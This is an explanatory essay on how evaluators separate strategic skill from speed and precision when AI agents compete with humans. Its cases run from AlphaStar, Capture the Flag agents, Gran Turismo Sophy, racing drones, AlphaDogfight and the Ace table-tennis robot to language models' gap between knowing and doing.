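An evaluator can add a cap on actions within shorter time windows, but a very low cap would forbid bursts that people make. Capping actions over several window lengths would work better, provided each cap reflects how fast professionals act in combat and not their total APM.

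A cap on command rate also doesn't limit accuracy. A human who misplaces one click in ten will make about two mistakes in 22 commands, while AlphaStar will make none. To limit accuracy, an evaluator has to introduce errors, for example by moving each click a small random distance. Researchers who test programs on old Atari games sometimes use "sticky actions", where the game occasionally repeats the program's last action instead of accepting a new one.

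AlphaStar's delay also had a loophole, because the agent chose how long to wait before looking at the game again. Only the processing and network time, about 110 milliseconds, reliably slowed its fastest reactions.

In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oh, Rho and colleagues imposed a delay that their agents couldn't choose. They trained the agents for one-on-one duels in Blade & Soul, a game made by their employer, the South Korean company NCSOFT. Each fighter has three minutes to reduce the other's health to zero, using 44 skills that consume energy or take time to recharge. Some skills stun an opponent and others give protection against stuns, so a player has to guess what the opponent will do next and save the right skill for it.

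The researchers delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which they report as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides used the same class of fighter with the same skills. The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. The aggressive one received a larger penalty for every moment the fight continued and for keeping its distance, while the defensive one's reward gave more weight to its own health than to damaging the opponent.

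| Agent | Average length of a game | Games won against a baseline program | Record against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67 seconds | 59.5% | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 92 seconds | 63.8% | 5–7 |
| Defensive | 180 seconds | 63.2% | 5–5 |

The aggressive agent did slightly worse than the others against the baseline program, but far better against people. In interviews, the professionals explained that they often need a short break between exchanges, and this agent never let them have one. The delay made the agent about as slow as a human to respond to a single event, but it could keep responding for a whole minute without tiring.

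These samples are small, and the two professionals who played most of the games chose how many to play against each agent. Still, an evenly matched player would win 11 or more games out of 12 only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The result is also hard to attribute to one ability, because attacking without a pause is a strategic choice that works partly because a program does not tire.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list seven ways in which a match between a human and a machine can be unfair. The two sides may differ in what they observe (input), how they can act (output), how long they have practised (experience), what reference material they can use (knowledge), how much they can calculate (compute), how their state of mind affects them (psychology), and what they know about the world outside the game (common sense). The need for breaks would be a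 psychological difference, since that category includes mental fatigue. They argue that a match could be completely fair only if the machine was essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

Evaluators can separate strategic competence from mechanical precision without making a match completely fair. Differences in input, output and fatigue matter most, because they affect how well a player can carry out a plan. A program that learns better plans from two hundred years of practice is a better strategist, even if that much practice is an unfair advantage. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Canaan and colleagues point out that a robot arm wouldn't have made it a better Go player.

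### Handicap tests

A handicap test estimates how much an unrestricted program gains from its speed or accuracy. Evaluators take a finished program, make one ability worse in steps and record how often it still wins. Training a program under an interface limit doesn't provide this estimate, because the results only show how well the program plays with that limit.

DeepMind ran tests of this kind on agents that play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it home, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Players can send opponents back to their starting area by "tagging" them with a gadget. The agents saw only the screen image and their game points.

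*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) compared the agents with 40 people experienced in first-person games. On maps new to both sides, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans.

| Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent appearing to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
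| The same, counting only successful tags | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

The agents were much faster and more accurate overall, but humans made a far larger share of their tags at long range. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest this was because humans had a sharper picture and finer controls.

The researchers then made the agents miss more often, without retraining them. The agents played against a team of the game's scripted bots, set to the middle of five difficulty levels, and became less likely to win as their accuracy fell. At roughly human accuracy, they were still more likely to win than humans, although their average margin in flags was about the same as humans'.

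This is good evidence that the agents didn't win through accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that they were better strategists, because they still responded about twice as fast as humans. The comparable flag margins also suggest that accuracy had contributed a lot to the size of the agents' wins.

In a separate test, the researchers slowed the agents' successful tags. The agents' chance of winning didn't change until their average response time passed 375 milliseconds, and at 448 milliseconds it dropped to 85 per cent. Humans averaged 627 milliseconds, so the test doesn't show how the agents would do at human speed. Strong human players didn't respond significantly faster than average ones, so something other than response time must separate the two, at least in this group.

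Lowering one ability at a time can also miss an advantage that two abilities provide together. Suppose an agent has these chances of winning (the numbers are invented):

| | Superhuman speed | Human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Human accuracy | 85% | 45% |

Testing an agent's speed and accuracy separately can understate their combined effect. A fast agent can make up for missed shots by firing again, and an accurate one needs fewer shots. An agent might therefore lose only five percentage points if an evaluator removes either advantage alone, but 45 if the evaluator removes both. Jaderberg and colleagues report separate tests of accuracy and response time, which can't rule out an interaction like this.

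The evaluators also didn't retrain the agents after reducing their accuracy. An agent that learned to play with 80 per cent accuracy may have learned to start fights that only an accurate player should start, and it will keep starting them after its aim gets worse. With retraining, it could learn to avoid those fights. Similarly, an agent that relied on fast Stalkers might keep building them after losing its speed. The test therefore probably underestimates how well the agents could play with human accuracy, which strengthens the case that they had other abilities.

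The agents also had a strategic weakness. On a familiar map, their routes were predictable enough for people with slower reactions and worse aim to beat them. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had studied the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps, and talked to each other during games so that they could capture flags while avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, the same testers won only 25 per cent of the time and drew another 6.3 per cent.

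### Estimating both abilities from a player's errors

An evaluator can't adjust a person's accuracy in steps, and may not be able to see inside another company's program. Often the only evidence is a record of what the player did. In darts, the record shows where each dart landed, but not where the player was aiming. A dart may land in a poor place because the throw was inaccurate or because the player chose a poor target.

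Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024) estimate both abilities together in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*. Archibald and two other colleagues introduced the distinction in 2010, in simulated pool experiments that varied computer players' strategic and execution skill. In the 2024 model, a darts player picks a target t, and the dart lands at x, which is t plus a random error. The landing points follow a bell curve centred on t with spread σ, so a smaller σ means a more accurate player.

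Players don't always pick the best target. The model gives each target this probability:

P(t | σ, λ) = e<sup>λV(t, σ)</sup> / Σ<sub>t′</sub> e<sup>λV(t′, σ)</sup>

V(t, σ) is the average score from aiming at t with that player's accuracy, and the sum covers every target. λ measures the quality of the player's decisions. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ rises the player chooses the best target more reliably. Mistakes that lose many points are also rarer than mistakes that lose few.

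The evaluator never sees t, so the model adds up all the targets the player might have chosen:

P(x | σ, λ) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t | σ, λ) φ(x; t, σ)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x when the player aims at t. The method starts with a list of possible combinations of σ and λ and a probability for each. After every throw, it multiplies each probability by P(x | σ, λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability toward the combinations under which the observed throws are more likely.

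A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how this separates the two abilities. A board has a strip 2 centimetres wide worth 10 points and, well away from it, a strip 6 centimetres wide worth 6 points. Players aim at the middle of whichever strip they choose. A steady player lands within 1 centimetre of that point 90 per cent of the time, and averages 9 points on the narrow strip and about 6 on the wide one. A shaky player lands that close only 30 per cent of the time, and averages 3 points on the narrow strip and about 4.5 on the wide one. Good choosers pick the strip with the higher average for their own accuracy nine times in ten, and poor choosers pick at random.

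Suppose someone throws three darts that all land around the wide strip. If the four types of player were equally likely beforehand, the evaluator's conclusion depends on how closely the darts cluster.

| Type of player | All three darts within 1 cm of the middle | One dart within 1 cm, two further out |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, good chooser | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Steady, poor chooser | 79.3% | 0.9% |
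| Shaky, good chooser | 17.1% | 84.6% |
| Shaky, poor chooser | 2.9% | 14.5% |

A steady player who chooses at random aims at the wide strip half the time and lands near its middle on 90 per cent of those throws, so each dart has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of landing there. For a shaky player who chooses well, the chance is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The chances of landing all three darts there are about 0.091 and 0.020, so a tight cluster suggests a player with good aim and poor judgement. If the two outlying darts in the other case still hit the wide strip, both players scored 18, and an evaluator who looked only at the scores couldn't tell them apart.

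Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested their joint method, which estimates accuracy and decision-making together, on simulated players of known accuracy in a one-dimensional version of darts. They compared it with an older method that uses only the scores and assumes that every player chooses perfectly, so it underestimates the accuracy of a steady player who picks bad targets. For the players who made the worst decisions, only the joint method came close to the right accuracy within 1,000 throws. A version that estimated both abilities but stored the results separately also did badly, because it did not record which levels of accuracy and judgement went together, such as a steady hand with poor judgement or a shaky hand with good judgement.

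The method assumes that a player's errors are symmetrical, centred on the target and the same for every target, that the player knows their size, and that neither ability changes over time. In their follow-up, Nieves-Rivera and Archibald allowed for errors that are lopsided or change over time. In simulated darts, the new method did much better than the original when a player's errors spread further in one direction than another, and about as well when they spread about equally in all directions.

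Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also tried both methods on the 2021 fastballs of six Major League Baseball pitchers, three of the best and three of the worst by walks per inning, a common measure of control. From the estimated errors, they calculated how often a pitch aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land inside it. For Jacob deGrom, one of the best, the old method gave 54 per cent and the new one 98 per cent. Under the new method, Tucker Davidson, one of the worst, scored 95 per cent and Corey Kluber, one of the best, scored 90. Nobody knows where these pitchers were aiming, so they couldn't tell which estimates were more accurate. Reporting only one of deGrom's two figures would make the result look far more certain than it is.

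*Decision-making and execution skill estimation in continuous action space domains* (Nieves-Rivera, 2025), a dissertation on these methods, includes a preliminary study of their practical value. StarCraft would be a much harder case than baseball. The method requires V, the value of each choice at each level of accuracy. In a game with many steps, V has to cover an action's effect on the rest of the game, assuming good play afterwards, and nobody can calculate that for StarCraft. AlphaStar's commands also went exactly where it sent them, so its σ was effectively zero. Its advantages in speed and attention aren't random errors, so an evaluator would have to model them differently.

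### Expert review

Strong players can judge a plan even when nobody can calculate its value. Much of the evidence about AlphaStar's scouting, walls and choice of army comes from experienced players who watched its replays. But their judgments depend on assumptions about what the AI could carry out, and those assumptions may be wrong.

In an article for Imperial College London, Haugh describes a 2018 darts match between Peter Wright and Gerwyn Price. Wright needed 18 points to win the leg, and a leg has to end on a double, so the obvious plan was to throw all three darts at double nine. Instead, he aimed at the single two and hit it. That left him needing double eight, which he missed twice, and Price won the leg. Commentators questioned the decision, but it was Wright's best strategy according to a model of his accuracy at different targets.

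The commentators knew darts well, but they lacked a detailed model of Wright's throwing and had just watched the plan fail. Reviewing AlphaStar's games is harder, because no human has ever played StarCraft with that kind of control. Evaluators could reduce both problems by telling reviewers how fast and accurate the player is and stopping the recording before the result of a decision becomes clear. Removing the players' names would also help, because reviewers who know that one side is a program may look for brilliance or stupidity.

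Software can do some of the reviewing without a predefined list of behaviors. Jaderberg and colleagues cut Capture the Flag games into two-second pieces and used a program to sort similar pieces into 32 groups. Some groups matched tactics that human players use, such as defending the home base, following a teammate, or waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Of the agents they studied, only those whose networks combined a fast and a slow timescale waited in the enemy base for the flag.

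The researchers also tested what information the agents' networks held by training simple classifiers to identify 200 yes-or-no facts about the game from a network's internal state. One such fact was whether both flags were lying away from their bases. On a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect, the classifier for that fact scored 91 per cent with the full agent and 70 per cent with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. This shows that the full agent had better information about the flags, but not that it used the information well. A tactic that looks familiar may still come at the wrong time.

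### Matches between programs with the same controls

An evaluator can also match two programs that use the same interface against each other. DeepMind's actions-per-minute (APM) ablation gave agents different limits on their actions. If the evaluator instead keeps the limits the same and varies only the training, neither program can win by being allowed to act faster.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared their full Capture the Flag agents with simpler versions that saw the same screen and used the same controls. A version trained by self-play, with rewards only for winning and losing, learned nothing useful. Another version, rewarded for events such as capturing a flag, levelled off below strong human players. The full agents performed well above those players. But stronger agents also tended to respond faster than weaker ones. Strategy can't account for the whole difference, because the stronger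 agents had also learned to use the controls better.

Oh and colleagues ran a more closely matched experiment with their fighting agents. They trained two agents in each of the three styles for the same number of steps. One of each pair practised against opponents of all three styles, and the other only against its own. Each agent then played opponents it had never met in training, drawn from the other two styles.

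| Style | Win rate after practice against all styles | Win rate after practice against its own style |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Balanced | 79.6% | 72.1% |
| Defensive | 75.3% | 56.5% |

Varied practice helped the defensive agent most and the aggressive agent hardly at all. Oh and colleagues explain that when one fighter attacks constantly, the other has to fight back, so an aggressive agent faces much the same kind of fight whoever it plays. A defensive agent has to deal with whatever its opponent does. The choice of practice opponents produced the gain, but the gain may not all be strategic, because meeting more styles can also improve an agent's timing.

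An evaluator could have the same program control the fighters on both sides, so that the two agents being tested choose only the plans. The evaluator would then have to decide where a plan ends and its execution begins. An agent whose best ideas depend on unusual control also couldn't use them.

### Elon Musk's League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a public match with several of these limits, in which Grok 5, a planned language model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. In this game, as in Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy each other's main building. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports Musk's conditions that Grok would watch the game through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight would, and would react and click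 no faster than an average human. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best*, Musk also said that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge on X, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, replied that he was open to discussing it. *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* (Outlook Respawn, 2025) reported that T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, expected his team to win.

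The match doesn't appear to have taken place. When Musk proposed it, Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026. In July the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 instead, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as its smartest model yet. According to the AI vendor CometAPI, Musk said on a SpaceX earnings call in August that Grok 5 was planned for release before the end of 2026.

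His conditions are stricter than the ones AlphaStar faced in its ten wins over professionals. Grok would have to use a camera instead of a direct feed of game data. Limiting it to average human speed would probably make it slower than T1, since professionals tend to be faster than average. But as reported, the conditions include no limit on accuracy. A program that works from a picture can still judge more exactly than a person whether an enemy is within range, as Canaan and colleagues point out. A limit on the average click rate would also allow bursts of faster clicking.

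The organisers would also need to decide how Grok's five characters communicate. Canaan and colleagues quote a critic who compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". If one model controlled all five characters, it could coordinate an attack without the talking that T1's players would need.

If the organisers controlled for accuracy, bursts and communication, a win for Grok would be strong evidence of strategic competence, especially over enough games for T1 to look for weaknesses. A loss would be harder to interpret, because Grok might choose good plans and still lose by misreading the picture or reacting more slowly than T1. To test these explanations, the organisers could replay the match giving Grok direct game data, then with its reaction times matched to T1's, and then with both changes together.

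## Racing, air combat and table tennis

Musk's conditions for Grok would limit a program to roughly human vision and dexterity. Racing and robot sports come closer to that than StarCraft does, because the machine drives the same car as its opponent, flies a drone of the same weight or hits the same ball. As with AlphaStar, the question is how much of the machine's win would remain if the human had equal control, but these contests raise it more directly.

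In a time trial, each competitor tries to finish a course as fast as possible with nobody in the way, so success depends almost entirely on precision. In a race between several cars, a dogfight or a table-tennis match, a competitor may also have to anticipate, block or deceive an opponent.

### Gran Turismo Sophy alone on the track

Gran Turismo is a PlayStation driving game known for its realistic physics. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that outperformed the fastest of more than 50,000 human players. Its successor, Gran Turismo Sophy, developed by Sony's research company Sony AI, could also race against other cars. On 2 July 2021, three top drivers each tried to beat Sophy's lap time on a different track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman,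 Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

The game applied the same physics to everyone, so Sophy couldn't brake harder than a person. But Sophy received the exact coordinates of the track's edges for about the next six seconds of driving, along with the load and slip on each tyre, all of which human drivers had to estimate. The humans had some advantages too. They could change gear and adjust the traction control, which Sophy couldn't, and their steering wheels sent 60 updates a second, compared with 10 from Sophy.

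Sophy responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while a commonly quoted figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250. To test how much this mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent for Maggiore with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions still lapped faster than any human. Each version could adapt to its delay while retraining, unlike the Capture the Flag agents whose aim researchers made worse.

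The test shows that fast reactions didn't win the time trials. It is much weaker evidence about racing against other cars, because nothing unexpected happens on an empty track. An agent with a map knows where the next corner is and can start braking earlier to allow for the delay, but it can't do that when the car in front brakes without warning.

Some of Sophy's advantage on the empty track also came from its choice of speed and racing line. Fraga said it carried more speed into corners and found a line that drivers had never realised was possible. People can copy a line, and after seeing Sophy's, Gallo improved his best lap at Maggiore to 114.181 seconds, faster than the Sophy lap that had beaten him. He may have improved through practice anyway, but he still had human control of the car, so a driver could close at least that gap without matching Sophy's control.

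Later agents drove from camera images. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) calls an agent superhuman only if it beats the fastest human in a set of more than 130,000 laps for each scenario. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that Sophy's exact data about the track and its opponents is easy to get in a simulator but hard in the real world. Full-size driverless cars at first lacked the simulated agents' advantage over humans in control. According to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), the best one at a 2024 event in Abu Dhabi was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, though lap times improved drastically the following season.

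### The lost team race and the rematch

Sophy won all three time trials but lost the team event on the same day. Four copies of it faced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in three races, scored by finishing position, with double points for the last race. The humans won 86–70. Sophy lost despite being the faster driver, so racing must require something that a time trial doesn't test.

In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won 104–52. Since the first event, Wurman and colleagues had improved its training, enlarged its network, adjusted some of its inputs and rewards, and given it a better mix of opponents, so the scores can't show which change mattered most.

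Their other experiments do show how much an agent's practice opponents matter. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself was badly prepared for people, who may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than it expects. The agent then hits the car in front and receives a penalty. Agents that practised only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, while agents that practised against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

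Some skills also need an opponent's cooperation. A car close behind another meets less air resistance, so it can build up speed and then pull out to pass. If every practice opponent drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. The researchers asked a retired Gran Turismo competitor to identify such situations and staged them in training, using simple controllers to keep the other car on a chosen path.

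Sophy learned to respond to its opponents. In one corner of the July race, two of its cars took different lines to pass two human drivers who were protecting the inside. But Wurman and colleagues describe it as "lacking strategic savvy". It usually passed on a straight at the first opportunity, even when this left the other driver enough room to pass back the same way. It also fought to get past opponents who were about to slow down for a penalty, when it could have waited and passed them easily.

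Sophy's speed made up for many of these mistakes. In October, once a Sophy car had a small lead, the humans couldn't catch it. At Sarthe, the Sophy car that started in first place collided with a human driver, slid off the track and fell to last, then won the race. A driver no faster than the others would be unlikely to recover like that. If the humans had been able to lap as fast as Sophy, its overtaking might have kept the races close, but it probably wouldn't have won 104–52. In July, it had lost even with faster car control.

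### Drones that couldn't see their opponents

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Swift was the first autonomous drone to beat champions at this sport, winning 15 of its 25 races against three of them in 2022. The result appeared in *Nature* the next year. Swift navigated with a stereo camera and motion sensors, and controlled its thrust and rotation with the same kinds of commands as human pilots.

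Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) later tried to make the hardware more equal. In *On Your Own*, they gave human pilots copies of their autonomous drone, with lead-filled replicas replacing its computer and stereo camera to match the weight and balance. The fastest pilot was Minchan Kim, a world champion. They developed the autonomous system on the first track, where external cameras could measure the drone's exact position, but the laps in this table used only onboard sensors.

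| Track | Kim's average lap | Kim's best lap | Drone's average lap | Drone's best lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with external measurement available | 4.71 s | 3.84 s | 4.65 s | 4.40 s |
| Second, without it | 5.80 s | 5.05 s | 6.02 s | 5.92 s |

Kim flew the fastest lap on both tracks, but the drone was more consistent. On the second track, its lap times varied only about a seventh as much as his. This consistency is a form of precision, and it let the drone match the champion's average lap time on the first track.

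The two also raced each other on the second track, where the autonomous drone crashed four times. Three of those crashes were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them. The autonomous drone followed a route that the researchers had calculated in advance, and its vision system detected gates but not other drones. Bosello and colleagues conclude that the human was more adaptable and that the drone was consistent "even to a fault".

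A drone can win without that adaptability if its opponents never get in its way. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology entered MonoRace, a drone that used a single camera and motion sensors, in a competition in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament of two-lap races. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The organisers' results list no finishing times for its human opponents or for either side in the final. No human in the tournament has a recorded time under 19 seconds, so MonoRace was much faster than its rivals when it finished.

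MonoRace couldn't detect other drones. This caused no trouble against the champions, but in a race between four autonomous drones, it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and placed third. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the four-drone race as a test of avoiding collisions and choosing a good racing line. The races against humans were more like two time trials run at once.

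MonoRace therefore didn't beat the champions by anticipating or blocking them. If its control had been only as good as theirs, it would have been left with only what it had learned about the fastest route and how much risk to take. The researchers also influenced how much risk it took, by training several networks, some faster and some safer, and deciding which to fly. The safest network completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights, while the one that won the solo time trial completed five of its seven. For the races against people, the team chose the fastest network.

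### AlphaDogfight and the head-on attack

A dogfight has no course to follow, so each pilot's best move depends on what the other does. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs fought each other in a simulator. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot. Both flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns, and the program won all five fights.

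Critics made two main objections. One was that the program received perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, while the pilot had to track the enemy through a virtual-reality headset. The other was that the program relied on firing while the two aircraft flew head-on at each other. Air Force training rules forbid this attack because the aircraft could collide.

The attack suited a program because it left little time to aim. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 200 metres per second each, the distance between them closes at 400 metres per second. A gun that is useful between 900 and 150 metres can then be fired for less than two seconds. A pilot who takes a quarter of a second to react to a change loses 100 metres of the approach and still has to aim, while a program with exact data can correct its aim throughout the approach.

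Like AlphaStar's use of Stalkers, the head-on attack was a good choice for a player with exceptional control. It was also a better choice in the simulator than in the air, where a pilot who misjudges the pass may die. If the human could have aimed as well as the program, neither side would have had a clear advantage in a head-on pass, and the fights would have depended more on manoeuvring behind the opponent. The program might still have won some of them, but the 5–0 score gives little reason to expect that it would have won them all. DARPA could have tested this by forbidding head-on shots, adding realistic errors to the program's data and then retraining it.

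DARPA then tested such programs in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew close-range engagements against an F-16 with a human pilot, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A to take over if needed. These flights followed the training rules that the simulated fights had ignored. DARPA announced them in 2024 without saying who won, so they are evidence that a program can fly this kind of fight safely, but not that it can beat a human pilot.

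### Ace, a table-tennis robot

Ace is an eight-jointed robot from Sony AI that plays table tennis under nearly standard rules. In April 2025 it played five elite players and two professionals. According to Gizmodo, it beat three of the elite players and lost to both professionals, then won one of two matches against professionals that December.

The robot improved quickly after that. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists the robot's matches against eight current or recently ranked professionals between February and April 2026. It beat seven of them at least once. (*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, by Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), counts eight out of nine, perhaps because one player appears twice in the results.) Outside umpires attended the robot's matches against four of these players.

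| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5th, women | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13th, women | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99th, men | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211th, men | 50% |

Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence.

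Ace's arm isn't much faster than a professional's. Mukai and colleagues timed two players from a Japanese professional league, who each hit the ball about once a second in match rallies. The shortest interval between hits was 0.67 seconds. Ace can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds. Its racket reaches 22 metres per second, compared with about 20 in an elite player's smash. Professionals also put more spin on the ball than Ace can.

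Ace's larger advantage is in seeing and reacting. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) explains that 12 cameras track the ball and measure its spin, and that Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. The ball often takes less than 250 milliseconds to travel between players, so a person who waited to see where it was going would have almost no time to move. People therefore have to predict a shot from the opponent's body and habits. Ace can wait until the opponent has hit the ball, which should make it much harder to deceive. Hirano said it always seemed to be waiting wherever she sent the ball.

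She also missed the psychological side of a match. Against a person, she might attack more when ahead, to demoralize her opponent, or guess where they expected her next serve. Neither worked against Ace. It was also hard to read because it moved into position early and stopped before it hit the ball.

Ace makes some choices of its own, though they may be fairly simple. For the 2026 matches, its network could play nine kinds of shot (three directions, each with three kinds of spin), and Ace sampled from these to vary its play. Random variety makes a player harder to predict, but it isn't the same as choosing a shot because the opponent is out of position. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that the team's *Nature* paper on the 2025 version concentrated on physical skill, and that tactics and strategy could still improve.

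Professionals already put more spin on the ball than Ace does, and if they could also react in 20 milliseconds, Ace would probably lose most of its advantage over them. Sony AI could test this by retraining Ace with a delay of about 200 milliseconds, as it did with Sophy. The result would be more informative than Sophy's, which came from an empty track, because Ace would have to start predicting what its opponent will do.

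### Two robots with the same control

Humanoid robots are much weaker at table tennis. In August 2026 one rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at a showcase in Beijing. The humanoids there relied on ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). But researchers have used a humanoid to run an equal-control comparison, which is missing for the stronger machines.

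Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, divided their robot's software into two parts. One chooses which of nine areas of the table to aim for, based on the ball's recent path, both players' positions and the robot's previous target. The other moves the body to hit the ball there, and receives no information about the opponent's position. The researchers trained the second part first, froze it and put it in two simulated robots, so the two differed only in how they chose their targets.

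| Opponent's way of choosing a target | Points won by the robot with the learned strategy |
|---|---|
| Always the centre | 88.9% |
| At random | 81.9% |
| The area furthest from the other player | 73.1% |

The lead was large and came entirely from choosing better targets. If points are independent, a player who wins 73 per cent of them wins about 99 per cent of games to 11.

The learned strategy tended to aim away from the opponent and away from its own previous target. It beat the rule of always aiming as far from the opponent as possible, perhaps because that rule is predictable or sometimes picks targets that are hard for the robot to hit. The robot's own physical errors were present during training, so it could learn which shots were worth attempting.

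But all three opponents followed simple rules, and none tried to anticipate or deceive the robot. The simulation also left out spin, which matters a lot in real table tennis. The experiment shows that choosing good targets can decide a match between players with equal physical ability, but not that the robot could outthink a skilled person.

The real robot then beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, with external cameras tracking the ball and the player's position. The two players no longer had equal control of the ball, so these scores could reflect better targets, more reliable returns or both. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have the robot play the same person again, using the learned strategy in some games and always aiming at the centre in others. They would need to mix the order of the games because the person would be learning from each one.

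## Language models in games and the gap between plan and play

AlphaStar and Sophy were better at control than at strategy. General language models often have the opposite problem. They can describe a sensible plan for a game they never trained to play, but then fail to carry it out. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. A model has the relevant knowledge, or can say what an action would lead to, but doesn't use that knowledge when it acts.

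A model can fall short of its own plan for several reasons, and an evaluator needs a different test for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | The action suits a situation that has already passed | Pause the game while the model thinks |
| Poor perception | The model misreads the screen | Describe the screen in text |
| Lost track of state | The model acts on facts that have changed | Give it an accurate summary before each move |
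| Contradictory choice | The model's own reasoning favours a different action | Compare the reasoning with the action |

Strictly speaking, only a contradictory choice is a knowing-doing gap, because the model had everything it needed when it acted. A slow response is closer to a lack of mechanical precision.

### Right answers followed by wrong actions

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games. The hardest was NetHack, a dungeon game that waits for the player to move, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, completed about 1.5 per cent of the game on average.

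GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. Models also walked out of the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game immediately, even though they correctly identified this as a terrible move in a separate conversation.

A direct question is easier, though, because it draws the model's attention to rotten food, while a model in the middle of a game has to recall the danger without a reminder. But models also died from overeating when their instructions warned against it, so the lack of a reminder can't be the whole explanation.

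Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, ran a cleaner test, in which the model wrote down the right answer just before it acted. The game has a row of buttons, each of which pays a random reward around an unknown average, and the player gets 50 presses. A player who settles on a good button too early may never find a better one. A standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, deals with this by giving each button a score:

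score = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses)

The player presses the button with the highest score. A button with an average reward of 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04, and one with an average of 1.13 over three presses scores 1.71. An untried button scores higher than both because its bonus is infinite.

The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, 87 per cent of its calculations identified the right button. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for this figure, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

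Pressing a button takes no dexterity, so this was a failure of strategic competence. The model could describe a good strategy but lacked the skill to follow one.

The model could use information it already had, but it rarely took a risk to get more. When the researchers made it try every button once before choosing for itself, it nearly matched UCB. Training on rewards also helped, leading the smallest Gemma 2 model to try 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. In tic-tac-toe, that model lost nearly every game against a very strong search program before similar training and drew on average afterward.

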